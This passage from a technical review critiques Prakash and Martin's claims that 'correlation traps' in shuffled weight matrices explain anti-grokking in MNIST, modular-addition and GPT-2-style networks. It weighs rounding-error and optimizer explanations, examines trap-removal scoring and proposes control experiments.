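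Prakash and Martin averaged accuracy over several checkpoints in each phase and examined one checkpoint per phase in more detail. Training accuracy is perfect throughout. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

| | Before generalizing | At the peak | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test accuracy | 0.40 ± 0.28 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.68 ± 0.11 |
| Traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 3 to 7 (mean 4.88) |
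| Mean WeightWatcher alpha | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Test accuracy of the examined checkpoint | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Largest share of embedding energy at one frequency | 0.067 | 0.218 | 0.021 |
| Largest eigenvalue of each head's keys | 0.86 to 2.09 | 1.32 to 2.19 | 94 to 124 |
| Average lead of the correct answer, in logits | 4 | 22 | 182 |

As with the MNIST network, accuracy stays above chance. The transformer still answers most unseen pairs correctly, while random guessing would get less than 1 per cent right.

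The traps separate the phases more clearly here than in the MNIST network. None of the eight matrices has a trap in the first two phases, but they all have several in the last. The embedding and the second matrix of the ReLU block have the most, with seven each. Prakash and Martin report the last-phase counts as whole numbers without a spread, so the counts may come from a single checkpoint.

Prakash and Martin don't publish the extreme weights or the means of these matrices, so the cause of the traps is uncertain. Ordinary weights are unlikely to explain them, because the detachment threshold for a 128 by 128 matrix is 11.3σ, and the largest of 16,384 Laplace-distributed weights is typically about 7σ. The shuffled embedding also has more eigenvalues near zero than the Marchenko-Pastur law allows, which Prakash and Martin call rank collapse. This excess survives the shuffle, so it must come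 from the weights' values. For example, if 1 per cent of the entries held nearly all the squared weight, more than a quarter of the columns would contain none of those entries and would add eigenvalues near zero. Very large weights could explain both the traps and the apparent rank collapse.

### What changed inside the network

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a transformer like this one adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For inputs x and y, it gives each possible answer z a logit made up of terms of the form

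cos(2πf(x + y − z)/113)

Each term is largest when z is the correct answer. Using several frequencies f makes it easier to tell the correct answer from incorrect ones.

Prakash and Martin measured how the embedding's energy (the sum of its squared values) is distributed over these frequencies. Frequencies 6, 16, 49, 64, 97 and 107 have the most energy in every phase. They are three waves, because f and 113 − f describe the same wave. Together they hold 28 per cent of the energy before the network generalizes, 89 per cent at the peak and 12 per cent after the fall. An even distribution over all frequencies would give them about 5 per cent.

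The attention keys changed in a similar way. A key is a vector computed from each input token, and a head compares it with a query from the equals sign to set how much attention that token receives. In Prakash and Martin's own figures, the six rule frequencies hold 89 per cent of the keys' energy at the peak but only 14 per cent afterwards. This contradicts their statement that the late keys are still "tightly supported on the rule frequencies", from which they conclude that attention can't be responsible for the failure.

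The keys also grew. The largest eigenvalue of each head's keys, after subtracting their average, rose by a factor of 43 to 94, so the keys became about 7 to 10 times as long in their main direction. Long keys can make a head attend almost entirely to one of the two numbers. The attention weights would show whether this happened, but Prakash and Martin don't report them.

They do report the average logit for answers that are wrong by a given amount. The correct answer has the highest average in every phase. Its estimated lead over the next-highest answer, calculated from the strengths of the three waves, grows from about 4 logits before generalization to 22 at the peak and 182 after the fall. The estimate assumes that all three waves peak at the correct answer, and it reproduces the published ranking of the leading answers in each phase. The lead is an average over all pairs, so it can be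 much smaller for individual pairs, and it is negative for pairs the network gets wrong.

### Alpha moves in the opposite direction

In the MNIST network, the mean alpha fell from 2.9 at peak accuracy to 1.1 at the end of training. In the transformer it rose from 2.02 to 3.89, close to its value of 4.10 before the network generalized. The difference of 0.21 between the first and last phases is much smaller than the standard deviation across the eight matrices, which is 0.83 in the first phase and 0.68 in the last.

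This contradicts the general form of the June 2025 claim that alpha alone distinguishes the three phases. Alpha identifies the peak here, but it can't distinguish a network that has yet to generalize from one that has partly lost the ability. At the time, Prakash and Martin treated traps combined with an alpha below 2 as a sure sign of anti-grokking. That test would miss the transformer's fall in accuracy, because the lowest late alpha in the February table is 3.17. (The accompanying text wrongly says that some late layers have an alpha below 2.) Four of the eight matrices do have an alpha below 2 at the peak, when the network has no traps and answers nearly every unseen pair correctly.

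In February, Prakash and Martin changed the criterion to an average alpha above or below 2. But the first phase also meets that criterion, so only the traps distinguish the first phase from the last. They also suggest that traps and rank collapse make the late alphas unreliable. They may well be right, but then alpha would be least dependable in the phase it is supposed to detect.

Their other explanation is that the transformer overfits in every phase. They note that its matrices have unusually heavy-tailed spectra, with only one or a few very large eigenvalues at the peak, and they call this "rule-based memorization". However, the rule itself requires a few large eigenvalues, because each of the three waves needs a sine and a cosine, and these six directions hold 89 per cent of the embedding's energy. A network that has found this compact solution would be expected to have such a spectrum,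 and its accuracy on unseen pairs shows that the solution generalizes.

### Has the network forgotten how to add?

In the February paper, Prakash and Martin interpret the fall in accuracy as catastrophic forgetting caused by the traps, mainly because the heavy tail of the embedding's spectrum shrinks and its alpha rises. Catastrophic forgetting usually means that a network loses an old skill while learning from new data. Here the data stay the same, and the network still answers every training pair correctly.

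The rule is also still present. The strongest wave in the average logits is about seven times as large as it was at the peak, and the two weaker waves have grown even more. Memorized training pairs could raise the average logit of the correct answer, but they would add equal power at every frequency. The strongest late wave has eight times the power of the weakest of the three, so memorization alone can't explain the pattern.

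It seems more likely that other parts of the network's calculation have grown large enough to override the rule on about 40 per cent of test pairs. Extreme weights could contribute to this. An extreme weight in the embedding affects only one input number, and a spike at a single number spreads its energy equally over all frequencies. The weights behind the embedding's seven traps might therefore also explain part of its flatter frequency profile.

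One could test the forgetting hypothesis by keeping only the three waves in the late network's logits and measuring test accuracy again. The rule would still be intact if accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent, but damaged if accuracy stayed near 60 per cent.

In May, Prakash and Martin described the same results as overfitting. That better fits the perfect training accuracy and falling test accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the calculation grew. Overfitting and numerical failure are compatible explanations, because rounding errors or the optimizer could have started that growth and left the network fitting the training pairs but failing on others.

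### How rounding errors erase gradients

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function and penalizes a low probability for the correct answer. Let m be the margin, meaning the correct answer's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others. The loss is

log(1 + e^(−m))

and its gradient with respect to the correct logit is

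−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

The gradient shrinks as the network grows more confident, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero. Standard software computes it by subtracting 1 from the correct answer's probability, 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Because computers store numbers near 1 with limited precision, e^(−m) can be too small to change the sum 1 + e^(−m). The probability then rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes exactly 0. The gradients for the wrong answers remain slightly positive because their calculation does not involve this subtraction.

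Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this failure softmax collapse. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, using 40, 60 or 70 per cent of the pairs. Test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse began, which happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit arithmetic. With 40 per cent of the pairs, it began before the network had made any progress on the test set. When they removed the gradients for the correct answers at epoch 6,000 in a network that was still improving, its progress stopped in much the same way.

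They trace the problem to training that continues after a network has fitted its training set, when making all the logits larger can reduce the loss without changing any predictions. In their experiments, the updates to the output layer had a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 with the existing weights, so training mostly enlarged those weights. With squared error, this growth would eventually raise the loss, because logits that are too large overshoot their targets.

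Softmax collapse explains why learning stops. It doesn't by itself explain why a network that has already learned the rule would get worse.

### From lost gradients to damaged networks

The damage can come from the optimizer. Adam and its variant AdamW divide each update by a running estimate of gradient size plus a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradients stay tiny for a long time, the divisor becomes tiny too. If the gradient then suddenly grows, the step can be much larger than the gradient's size would suggest.

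Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) documented the resulting cycles in *The Slingshot Mechanism* before anyone had fully explained them. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay. Long after it had fitted the training set, its last-layer weights grew rapidly, the training loss jumped, and the growth stopped until the next cycle. They saw these "slingshots" with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with ordinary SGD. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ removed them. Test accuracy usually rose at the loss spikes, and the run with the largest ε had still not generalized after 500,000 steps, so they thought slingshots helped networks generalize.

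Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, showed that these spikes depend on rounding errors. The spikes disappeared when they calculated only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and left the weights in 32-bit. They trace the spikes to the gradients left after softmax collapse. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits add up to zero. Once the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero, the others add up to a small positive number, which pushes the output weights for all classes in a common direction. This shift and the average input to the output layer then reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Eventually some training examples fall back below the rounding limit, their gradients return, and the optimizer takes a much larger step. In one experiment, typical updates jumped from about 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴.

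They also tested the explanation by adjusting the gradients to make them sum to zero again, and the spikes disappeared. Without that correction, spikes occurred in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with four kinds of network, but not with a fifth, ResNet18. In modular division, each spike again came with a rise in test accuracy.

A spike can also undo much of what a network has learned. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the rounding limit at a margin of 16.6 for 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 for 64-bit. It introduces a version of cross-entropy that avoids the limit by calculating the small gradient directly, and compares it with the standard version in a two-layer network that learned a² + b² modulo 97, without LayerNorm or weight decay. Test accuracy reached 61 per cent with both versions. The standard version then hit the 32-bit limit at around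 step 1,250, and a spike reduced its accuracy to 23 per cent. With the corrected version, accuracy rose to 85 per cent. On a³ + b, a spike cut the standard version's accuracy from 60 to 21 per cent.

This is the closest evidence from another group to the late collapse that Prakash and Martin describe. It shows that rounding errors can make a network lose much of its test accuracy on a similar task. However, the network lost accuracy before it had fully generalized, and Barron and colleagues used an unusually small ε of 10⁻¹⁶ and did not count traps.

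Barron and colleagues attribute the different effects of spikes to what controls the size of the weights. If a network has LayerNorm before its output layer and no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights without enlarging the logits, which acts like a lower learning rate and can help. If a network has neither LayerNorm nor weight decay, nothing limits the damage. The transformer that Prakash and Martin trained has no LayerNorm, so it was in this more vulnerable group if it also had no weight decay.

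### Could rounding errors explain the transformer's fall?

Prakash and Martin don't report which loss they used, but the size of the logits strongly suggests cross-entropy, the loss in which softmax collapse can occur. The correct answer's average lead is 22 at the peak, whereas with squared error and targets of 1 and 0 it should be about 1.

At the peak, several wrong answers have nearly the same average logit as each other, which reduces the margin from 22 to about 20, still above the 32-bit rounding limit of 16.6. The late margin of roughly 180 is far above the 64-bit limit of 36.7. If the average is typical of the training pairs, many pairs would have lost their correct-answer gradients at either precision by the end.

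Ordinary training on typical pairs can't explain such a large margin either. At a margin of 180, the gradient is around 10⁻⁷⁸, far too small to make the logits grow. Barron and colleagues also found that AdamW with weight decay keeps the margin near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε. Appreciable weight decay would therefore be hard to reconcile with the margin late in training, unless a few difficult training pairs had much smaller margins than the rest.

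The main alternative to a numerical explanation is that the growth came from those difficult pairs. Their gradients would still be large enough to change the weights, and the network might fit them more confidently by enlarging all its logits, or by adding large weights that help with those pairs and harm others. This would be ordinary overfitting and would not require rounding errors. The distribution of margins over the training pairs would help to distinguish the two explanations. Rounding errors would be a serious candidate if nearly all the pairs were past the limit, but if a few had stayed well below it, they could have caused the growth.

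The common shift described by Liu and colleagues explains a fall in accuracy better than it explains the traps. The shift acts directly on the unembedding, but the traps appear in all eight matrices. Even in the unembedding, it leaves a trap only if it moves the mean of the whole matrix by more than about 0.09σ. A later spike could change all the matrices, but it is unknown whether it would create individual weights above 11σ.

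A trap caused by the mean of the unembedding would also be harmless to the network's predictions. Adding the same number to every entry changes all the logits for a given input by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between them, so every probability would stay the same in exact arithmetic. Subtracting the mean from this matrix and repeating the test would show whether the mean causes any of its five traps.

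### Optimizer instability in the MNIST network

The MNIST network used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic. Squared error involves no softmax, so softmax collapse can't explain the network's loss of accuracy. The optimizer could still have become unstable as the gradients shrank.

Thilak and colleagues illustrate how with a simplified version of Adam and a quadratic loss. Convergence is guaranteed if the loss's largest curvature is below

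2ε/η

where η is the learning rate. For the MNIST settings, this bound is 4 × 10⁻⁵. PyTorch's squared error averages over the ten outputs by default, which gives each output's bias a curvature of 0.2, about 5,000 times the bound. Exceeding it doesn't make a damaging spike inevitable, but the guarantee no longer applies. Liu and colleagues add that curvature tends to vanish late in training with cross-entropy but not with squared error. Instability without rounding errors is therefore more plausible in the MNIST network than in the transformer.

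AdamW can also create an extreme weight gradually. With the MNIST settings, one isolated gradient after a long period of near-zero gradients moves a weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total, or 0.016, if the gradient is well above 3 × 10⁻⁷. About 920 such gradients with the same sign, or one every 11,000 steps over ten million steps, would produce the reported weight of −14.78. With the weight decay from the comparison run, gradients at that rate would hold the weight at only about 0.3, which is too small to leave a trap. This would fit the smaller number of traps in that run.

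The pushes could come from a neuron that rarely responds to a particular training image, or from occasional instability. Prakash and Martin plot training accuracy, test accuracy and test loss, but training loss would be more informative, because it can spike briefly and the network can recover its training accuracy before the next checkpoint.

### The missing settings and a decisive run

Both reports on the transformer describe its architecture but omit the loss, optimizer, learning rate, ε, weight decay, batch size and numerical precision. They also omit the share of pairs used for training and, outside the plots, the number of training steps. In May, Prakash and Martin write that the supplementary code contains the exact settings. The February paper describes the experiment as a reproduction of Nanda and colleagues' work, which, according to Barron and colleagues, used 64-bit arithmetic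 for the loss. If Prakash and Martin kept that setting, the network could have peaked first and hit the rounding limit later.

Slingshots are easiest to produce when every step uses the whole training set. Liu and colleagues found that with smaller batches, some examples usually kept their gradients, which prevented sudden spikes, although the slower drift continued.

The best test would restart the transformer from its peak checkpoint, including the optimizer's running averages, and continue training in three separate runs. A control run would keep every setting. A second would use the corrected cross-entropy, since 64-bit arithmetic alone is not enough at such large margins. A third would use the corrected loss and also raise ε to 10⁻⁵. All three should record the training loss at every step, along with the margins, trap counts and largest weights, and the comparison should cover several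 random seeds. Because a larger ε slows learning, the third run would need to continue until its training loss matched that of the others.

If only the control run lost accuracy and developed traps, rounding errors would be the cause. If the corrected loss made no difference but a larger ε prevented the fall in accuracy, the optimizer would be the cause. If accuracy fell similarly in all three runs, without spikes in the training loss, that would be strong evidence for overfitting. For the MNIST network, comparing the usual ε with a larger one is enough, because its loss has no softmax to correct.

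## A GPT-2-style model and what happens when traps are removed

Prakash and Martin's third experiment tests whether the pattern from the digit classifier and the modular-addition network also appears in a larger transformer. Their May 2026 paper also describes a way to remove individual traps from all three networks and measure what changes. If traps cause the fall in test accuracy, removing them should partly reverse it.

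### Two-hop questions from a synthetic graph

The model is an eight-layer version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It was trained from scratch on facts about a made-up world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Boshi Wang and colleagues designed this benchmark in 2024 to study grokking in transformers.

An atomic fact links one entity to another through a relation, as in "Ann's employer is Acme". Two atomic facts that share an entity imply an inferred fact. If Acme's city is Paris, then the city of Ann's employer is Paris. The model receives the first entity and the two relations, and must produce the final entity without being given the middle one.

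Each entity has 20 outgoing facts, so there are 40,000 atomic facts. About 5 per cent form a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) pool, and the other 38,000 or so form the in-distribution (ID) pool. Prakash and Martin divide the questions into five sets:

| Set | In training? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ID atomic facts | Yes | Memory for single facts |
| OOD atomic facts | Yes | Memory for single facts in the separate pool |
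| Training inferred facts (ID) | Yes | The main training accuracy |
| Test inferred facts (ID) | No | The main test accuracy |
| Test inferred facts (OOD) | No | Whether the model can combine facts it has never seen combined |

The training set has about 479,000 inferred facts, or 12.6 for each ID atomic fact. The ID atomic facts imply roughly 722,000 inferred facts, so training covers about two thirds of them and the main test draws on the rest. This is a fairly mild test of generalization, because the model was trained to combine facts from the same pool.

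With batches of 512, 1.5 million steps are about 1,480 passes through the training set, far fewer than the two million passes of the MNIST run. The run uses AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.001. At those settings, a weight with no other updates would shrink by only 14 per cent over the whole run, so weight decay does little to limit large weights.

### Traps appear near the lowest test loss

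The model first memorizes its training questions, then learns to answer the test questions, and later loses much of that ability while its training accuracy stays nearly perfect. Prakash and Martin plot the number of traps in each layer, which is low while the model improves on the test questions and rises as its test accuracy falls. They publish the curves but no table of accuracies or counts, so the size of the effect is harder to compare with the other two experiments.

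They also report that the traps appear close to the point where test loss is lowest. This could make traps an earlier warning than accuracy, because test loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. This can happen when a model gives the same answers with more confidence, which increases the loss on its wrong answers. But growing confidence often comes with growing weights, which could also produce traps. Timing alone isn't enough to separate these effects, and a single run has only one such turning point to compare.

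The length of the run is unclear. Prakash and Martin list 1.5 million training steps in their settings, but in describing the removal test they give 1.5 million steps as the first checkpoint of the anti-grokking phase. If both were right, the decline would begin at the last checkpoint. The run probably lasted longer, since they describe a substantial decline as training continued.

Accuracy on atomic facts would help explain that fall. If the model still recalled single facts perfectly, it would have lost the ability to combine them for unseen questions, but the problem would be more general if it also forgot single facts. The settings list these accuracies among the results, but the discussion focuses on the inferred facts.

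A numerical cause is possible here too. The settings don't specify the loss function or AdamW's ε, but they do specify mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Language models normally use cross-entropy, so softmax collapse could occur. However, GPT-2 has a LayerNorm before its output layer, which should limit the damage from loss spikes, according to Barron and colleagues.

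The choice of matrices also differs between experiments. Prakash and Martin leave out GPT-2's positional embedding because it is a lookup table rather than an ordinary linear layer. But they include the modular-addition network's token embedding, which is also a lookup table and is one of the two matrices with the most traps.

### How to remove a trap

A trap is a feature of the shuffled matrix, but the network uses the original one. Removing a trap therefore requires finding which part of the original weights it came from. Prakash and Martin say that WeightWatcher does this mapping but don't write out the calculation. The following steps fit their description:

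1. Shuffle the weight matrix W and record where each entry went.
2. Compute the singular values and vectors of the shuffled matrix, and take the trap's component, T = suvᵀ.
3. Reverse the shuffle on the entries of T, so that each one returns to the position its weight came from. Call the result T₀.
4. Subtract T₀ from W and add random values of a matching size.
5. Run the changed network and compare its outputs and accuracy with the original's.

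The third step works because shuffling only moves entries around. The shuffled matrix is the sum of its components, so reversing the shuffle on each component gives matrices that add up to W. T₀ is therefore an exact part of the original weights, although it usually no longer has rank one.

In the fourth step, Prakash and Martin use a "matched" random vector but don't say which properties match. If the random values have the same sum of squares as T₀ and are spread evenly over the layer, they change each weight very little. For example, an entry of 100σ in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix produces a trap with a singular value of 110σ, and the replacement adds about 0.11σ to each weight.

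When a single extreme entry causes the trap, removal is close to resetting that weight. Let the entry have size θ in an N by N matrix. The earlier formulas for the trap's singular value and vectors imply that subtracting T₀ leaves about

σ⁴N²/θ³

of the original entry. For N = 1,000, this gives:

| Size of the entry | Amount subtracted | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| 40σ | 24.4σ | 15.6σ |
| 50σ | 42σ | 8σ |
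| 100σ | 99σ | 1σ |
| 200σ | 199.9σ | 0.1σ |

For an entry well above the detachment threshold, T also contains approximate copies of the other weights in the same row and column of the shuffled matrix. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, subtracting T therefore nearly erases 1,998 ordinary weights as well as the extreme one. These ordinary weights come from random places in the original layer, and a different shuffle would select different ones. The affected weights make up only 0.2 per cent of a matrix that size, but 1.6 per cent of a 128 by 128 matrix in the modular-addition network.

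### Removing one trap from a group can create new extreme weights

The procedure works less cleanly when several weights have nearly the same size. If a shuffled 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has two entries of 50σ in different rows and columns, they produce two traps of almost equal size. Noise can mix the two so that each trap's vectors have equally large components at both entries' coordinates.

The component of one such trap then has four large values of about 21σ. Two fall on the extreme entries. The other two fall on ordinary weights, where the row of one extreme entry crosses the column of the other. Subtracting the component reduces each extreme entry from 50σ to 29σ, but it also shifts the two ordinary weights by 21σ, which makes them large.

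Removing both traps together largely cancels the unwanted changes. But Prakash and Martin score traps individually, even though they attribute most traps in collapsed networks to small groups of weights. When those weights are close enough in size for their traps to mix, the removal procedure itself could cause part of the measured damage.

A useful control would be to directly reset only the extreme weights. Repeating each removal over many shuffles would show how much the result depends on which ordinary weights the removal affects.

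### The Jensen-Shannon score

Prakash and Martin want to identify important traps without training or test data. They feed random inputs to the original network and to a copy with a given trap removed, then measure how much the outputs differ.

For each input, let p and q be the softmax probabilities from the original and the changed network, and m their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

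D(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

D is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and ln 2 (about 0.693) if they don't overlap at all. The trap's score is the average of D over all the random inputs.

Suppose a network chooses among three answers. On one input, its probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the trap and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 without it, a divergence of 0.147. On a second input, removing the trap only changes them from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, a divergence of 0.00025. The score is the average of the two divergences, about 0.074, and nearly all of it comes from the first input.

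Prakash and Martin advise comparing scores only within one model, because the same change in prediction can produce very different scores in different models. The MNIST network's target outputs are 1 for the chosen digit and 0 for the others, which softmax turns into a probability of only 0.23 for the chosen digit. If removing a trap switches the network's choice to another digit, the divergence is therefore only 0.035. The same switch in a very confident classifier would give almost 0.693.

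High confidence can also hide changes. If one answer leads by 180 logits and removing a trap halves that lead, the probabilities barely change, so the score is practically zero. The definition divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. A higher temperature would make such changes visible, but the published scores use T = 1.

The random inputs are more artificial in some of the three experiments than in others. For modular addition, they are random tokens. If the last token is always the equals sign, each sequence is a real addition problem from the 12,769 pairs that make up the training and test sets. For the GPT-2-style model, most random sequences are meaningless. Even a sequence with the right form (an entity followed by two relations) describes a real path through the graph only about 1 per cent of the time, because each entity has 20 of the 200 relations.

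The MNIST network receives Gaussian noise with a preset mean and standard deviation, which makes every pixel active, whereas real images are black near the edges. Suppose the weight of −14.78 belongs to a pixel that is black in almost every test image. The weight would hardly affect test accuracy, but with noise matched to MNIST it would make its neuron's input vary by about 4.6, compared with 1.9 for all the other pixels together. Removing the weight could produce a high score without changing accuracy.

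### What happened in the three models

Prakash and Martin removed traps from the MNIST and modular-addition networks at the first, middle and last checkpoints of the anti-grokking phase. For the GPT-2-style model, they tested one layer, which they call representative, at only the first checkpoint of that phase. That test can't show whether traps in other layers behave the same way, or whether traps matter more as accuracy continues to fall.

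Within each model, the score closely followed the change in test performance when a trap was removed. Removing traps with scores near zero had little effect on accuracy, and the effect grew with the score. A user without test data could therefore use the score to decide which traps to examine.

Most removals either reduced test accuracy further, often along with training accuracy, or made very little difference. Some of the small effects were improvements. Prakash and Martin don't describe any removal that brought a network back near its best accuracy.

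The link between score and accuracy would probably exist for many kinds of damage, with or without traps. If an MNIST network gets 50 per cent of its test images right, and a change to its weights gives 10 per cent of the images a random new label, the network loses 5 percentage points on images it had right and gains about 0.6 on images it had wrong. A larger disturbance changes more outputs and so usually lowers accuracy more. Showing that the score reflects something specific to traps would require comparing these results with equally large changes elsewhere in the same layers.

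### A "harmful" trap can be one the network needs

Prakash and Martin call a trap harmful if replacing it either improves or hurts test accuracy, and benign if the effect is negligible. This puts opposite results under one label:

| Test accuracy after removal | Their label | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Harmful | The trap was reducing accuracy |
| Falls | Harmful | The network depends on the trap |
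| Barely changes | Benign | The trap has little effect on the finished network |

Only the first kind of trap is harmful in the ordinary sense. "Influential" would describe the first two more accurately. Removing every trap labelled harmful would usually make the network worse. The Jensen-Shannon score can't prevent this mistake because it measures only how much the outputs change, not whether they become more accurate.

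The results also bear on Prakash and Martin's claim in February that test accuracy drops "because one or more layers exhibit Correlation Traps". Most of the removals in May contradict the simplest version of this claim, in which a trap interferes with an otherwise sound network and removing it should help. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that removing traps can hurt, and suggest that removal takes away correlations the network had learned.

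Traps could still contribute to the decline in less direct ways. A large weight might help the network with some inputs and cause errors on others. The other layers may have adapted to the weight, so removing it at the end of training disrupts processing that worked. Several traps may have to be removed together before accuracy recovers. The evidence doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, but it doesn't favour them over the view that traps are a by-product of whatever damages the network.

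A better test would prevent traps from forming. One could restart training from the checkpoint with the best test accuracy and, after every step, cap each weight somewhat below its layer's detachment threshold. If accuracy stayed high, large weights would be a likely cause of the decline. If accuracy fell just as far without any traps, the decline would not require them. The result would be easier to interpret than the earlier comparison with weight decay, because the cap would affect far fewer weights.

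### Traps as a failure of averaging

Prakash and Martin use an idea from statistical physics to explain why traps might do harm. A quantity is self-averaging if its value in one large system is close to its average over many such systems. More precisely, its variance divided by the square of its mean goes to zero as the system grows. The spectrum of a large noise matrix is self-averaging.

They apply the idea to the average loss over n examples. If the individual losses are independent and each has variance 1, the average has variance 1/n. If every pair of losses also has a covariance of c, the variance is

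1/n + (1 − 1/n)c

and it never falls below c, however many examples there are. With 10,000 examples and c = 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. In the matrix of covariances, this shared variation appears as one very large eigenvalue.

Prakash and Martin distinguish two ways in which a large eigenvalue λ, with unit eigenvector v, can prevent averaging. The eigenvalue contributes λ(b·v)² to the variance of a sum that weights the coordinates by a vector b. In the localized form, v is concentrated on a few coordinates, and averaging fails if the sum depends heavily on them. In the diffuse form, v spreads over many coordinates, but λ is large enough to dominate the total variance.

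A trap's effect on the average of 1,000 coordinates depends on how its eigenvector is spread across them. If the eigenvalue is 12.1, an eigenvector spread equally over all the coordinates adds 0.0121 to the variance of the average, about twelve times as much as ordinary noise would produce in total. An eigenvector on a single coordinate adds only 0.0000121. A localized trap therefore matters only to quantities that give its few coordinates special weight.

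The theory goes back to John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, which stores patterns in the connections between simple units. In 1985, Daniel Amit and colleagues showed that storing too many patterns creates a "glassy" phase, with many stable states that depend on the particular patterns. By the 1990s, physicists were describing overfitting in similar terms, and weight decay and early stopping as ways to avoid the glassy phase.

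Traps are hard to connect to test error because a trap is an eigenvalue of a shuffled weight matrix, while the variance of the average loss depends on the covariances between losses on different examples. Prakash and Martin argue that a trap can make the test error fail to self-average if it overlaps with the directions the layer uses to generalize. They don't derive how large this effect is in a trained network.

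Once training has finished, the weights are fixed, and the accuracy on 10,000 independently chosen test images has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, with or without traps. The theory makes more sense as a claim about variation between training runs. It would then predict that networks with traps vary widely in test accuracy when they train on different samples of the same data, and that larger layers do not remove this variation. The published spreads in accuracy within a phase come from different checkpoints, so they don't test this prediction.

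A confirmed failure to self-average would mean that accuracy is unpredictable from run to run, but not necessarily low. Prakash and Martin accept that a trap of either form can be useful, harmful or benign.

In February, they had made the simpler argument that traps could give different random samples of the weights very different means. But if one entry in a million weights is 100σ, only one in a thousand random samples of 1,000 weights will contain it. Across all samples, that entry raises the variance of the sample mean by about 1 per cent.

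In November 2026, Martin changed the classification. He now treats traps as localized and distinguishes them from a second mechanism, in which many eigenvalues of the original matrix fluctuate together. He connects this second mechanism with an alpha below 2. He also proves that if a quantity's relative variance stays above v, and extreme deviations are not too dominant, the probability that it differs from its mean by more than a fraction √(v/2) of that mean has a fixed lower limit. If the fluctuations have the same fourth moment as a normal distribution, that limit is 1/12. The proof concerns any quantity that fails to self-average, and it doesn't establish that test error is such a quantity.

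The direct evidence for the localized form is weak, since Prakash and Martin found localization only of limited help in predicting which traps mattered. This is unsurprising for traps caused by extreme entries, because a larger entry makes the trap's vector more localized regardless of what the weight does in the network. The weight's effect on the outputs also depends on how often its input is active and how later layers use its neuron.

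### When a strong direction helps or hurts

Prakash and Martin compare traps with the strong directions that can lead to catastrophic overfitting in Li and Sonthalia's *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025). Li and Sonthalia analyse linear regression with more features than training examples. Infinitely many linear models then fit the training data exactly, and they study the one with the smallest weights. Their data vary equally in all directions except one, where the variance is larger, so the spike is in the data rather than in a shuffled weight matrix.

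The result depends on the number of features per example (c), the extra variance of the spike relative to the ordinary variance (γ), and how well the spike aligns with the direction that determines the target. Li and Sonthalia call overfitting benign if the error goes to zero as c grows, tempered if it approaches a positive number, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

When the target depends on the features in the same way along every direction, alignment lowers the error only if

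γ > c(c − 2)

For a perfectly aligned target with no label noise, their formula simplifies to

error = c(c − 1)(1 + γ) / (γ + c)²

in units of the ordinary variance, for a target direction of length 1. If the target direction is perpendicular to the spike, the error is 1 − 1/c, whatever the spike's strength. With ten features per example, that is 0.9, and alignment helps only if γ exceeds 80:

| Spike strength γ | Error, aligned target | Variance of the target | Share of variance unexplained |
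|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 2 | 74% |
| 8 | 2.50 | 9 | 28% |
| 80 | 0.90 | 81 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1,001 | 0.01% |

As an aligned spike grows, the error first rises and then falls. If γ grows in step with c, the error approaches c/4, which is catastrophic. If γ grows faster than c², overfitting is benign. The model therefore only partly supports the comparison with traps, because its strongest aligned spikes are harmless.

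The last two columns also show that "catastrophic" refers to the absolute error. A stronger spike makes an aligned target vary more. When γ equals c and both are large, the model still explains about three quarters of the target's variance, even though the error grows without limit as they increase. For a perpendicular target, the error stays below 1, but the model explains almost none of the variance.

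A closer parallel to harmful overfitting is the case where the target's relationship to the spike changes between training and testing. Li and Sonthalia show that overfitting then becomes catastrophic if the spike grows with c and the target direction is not perpendicular to the spike. If the target depends on the spike during training but not at test time, the model's errors grow with the spike while the target does not.

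Alignment can also hurt if the target depends much more or much less on the spike than on the other directions. If it depends half as strongly on the spike as on the other directions, and γ equals c, alignment helps only when there are between 2 and about 8.3 features per example. (The paper's text gives the ratio as 2, but the formula and the plotted example use one half.) A similar reversal occurred in three-layer ReLU networks, where alignment raised the error when the coefficient for the spike was 0.1, lowered it at 1, and raised it again at 10.

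In this model, whether a spike helps depends on how it relates to the target as well as on its strength. The shuffle test does not measure this relation for a trap. To measure it, one could return the trap's component to its original positions, multiply it entry by entry with the gradient of the test loss, and sum the products. Removing a small fraction of the component lowers the loss if the sum is positive and raises it if the sum is negative. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon score, this would separate traps that hurt the network from traps it needs, but it requires labelled test data.

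## OpenAI's gpt-oss models and extreme weights in large language models

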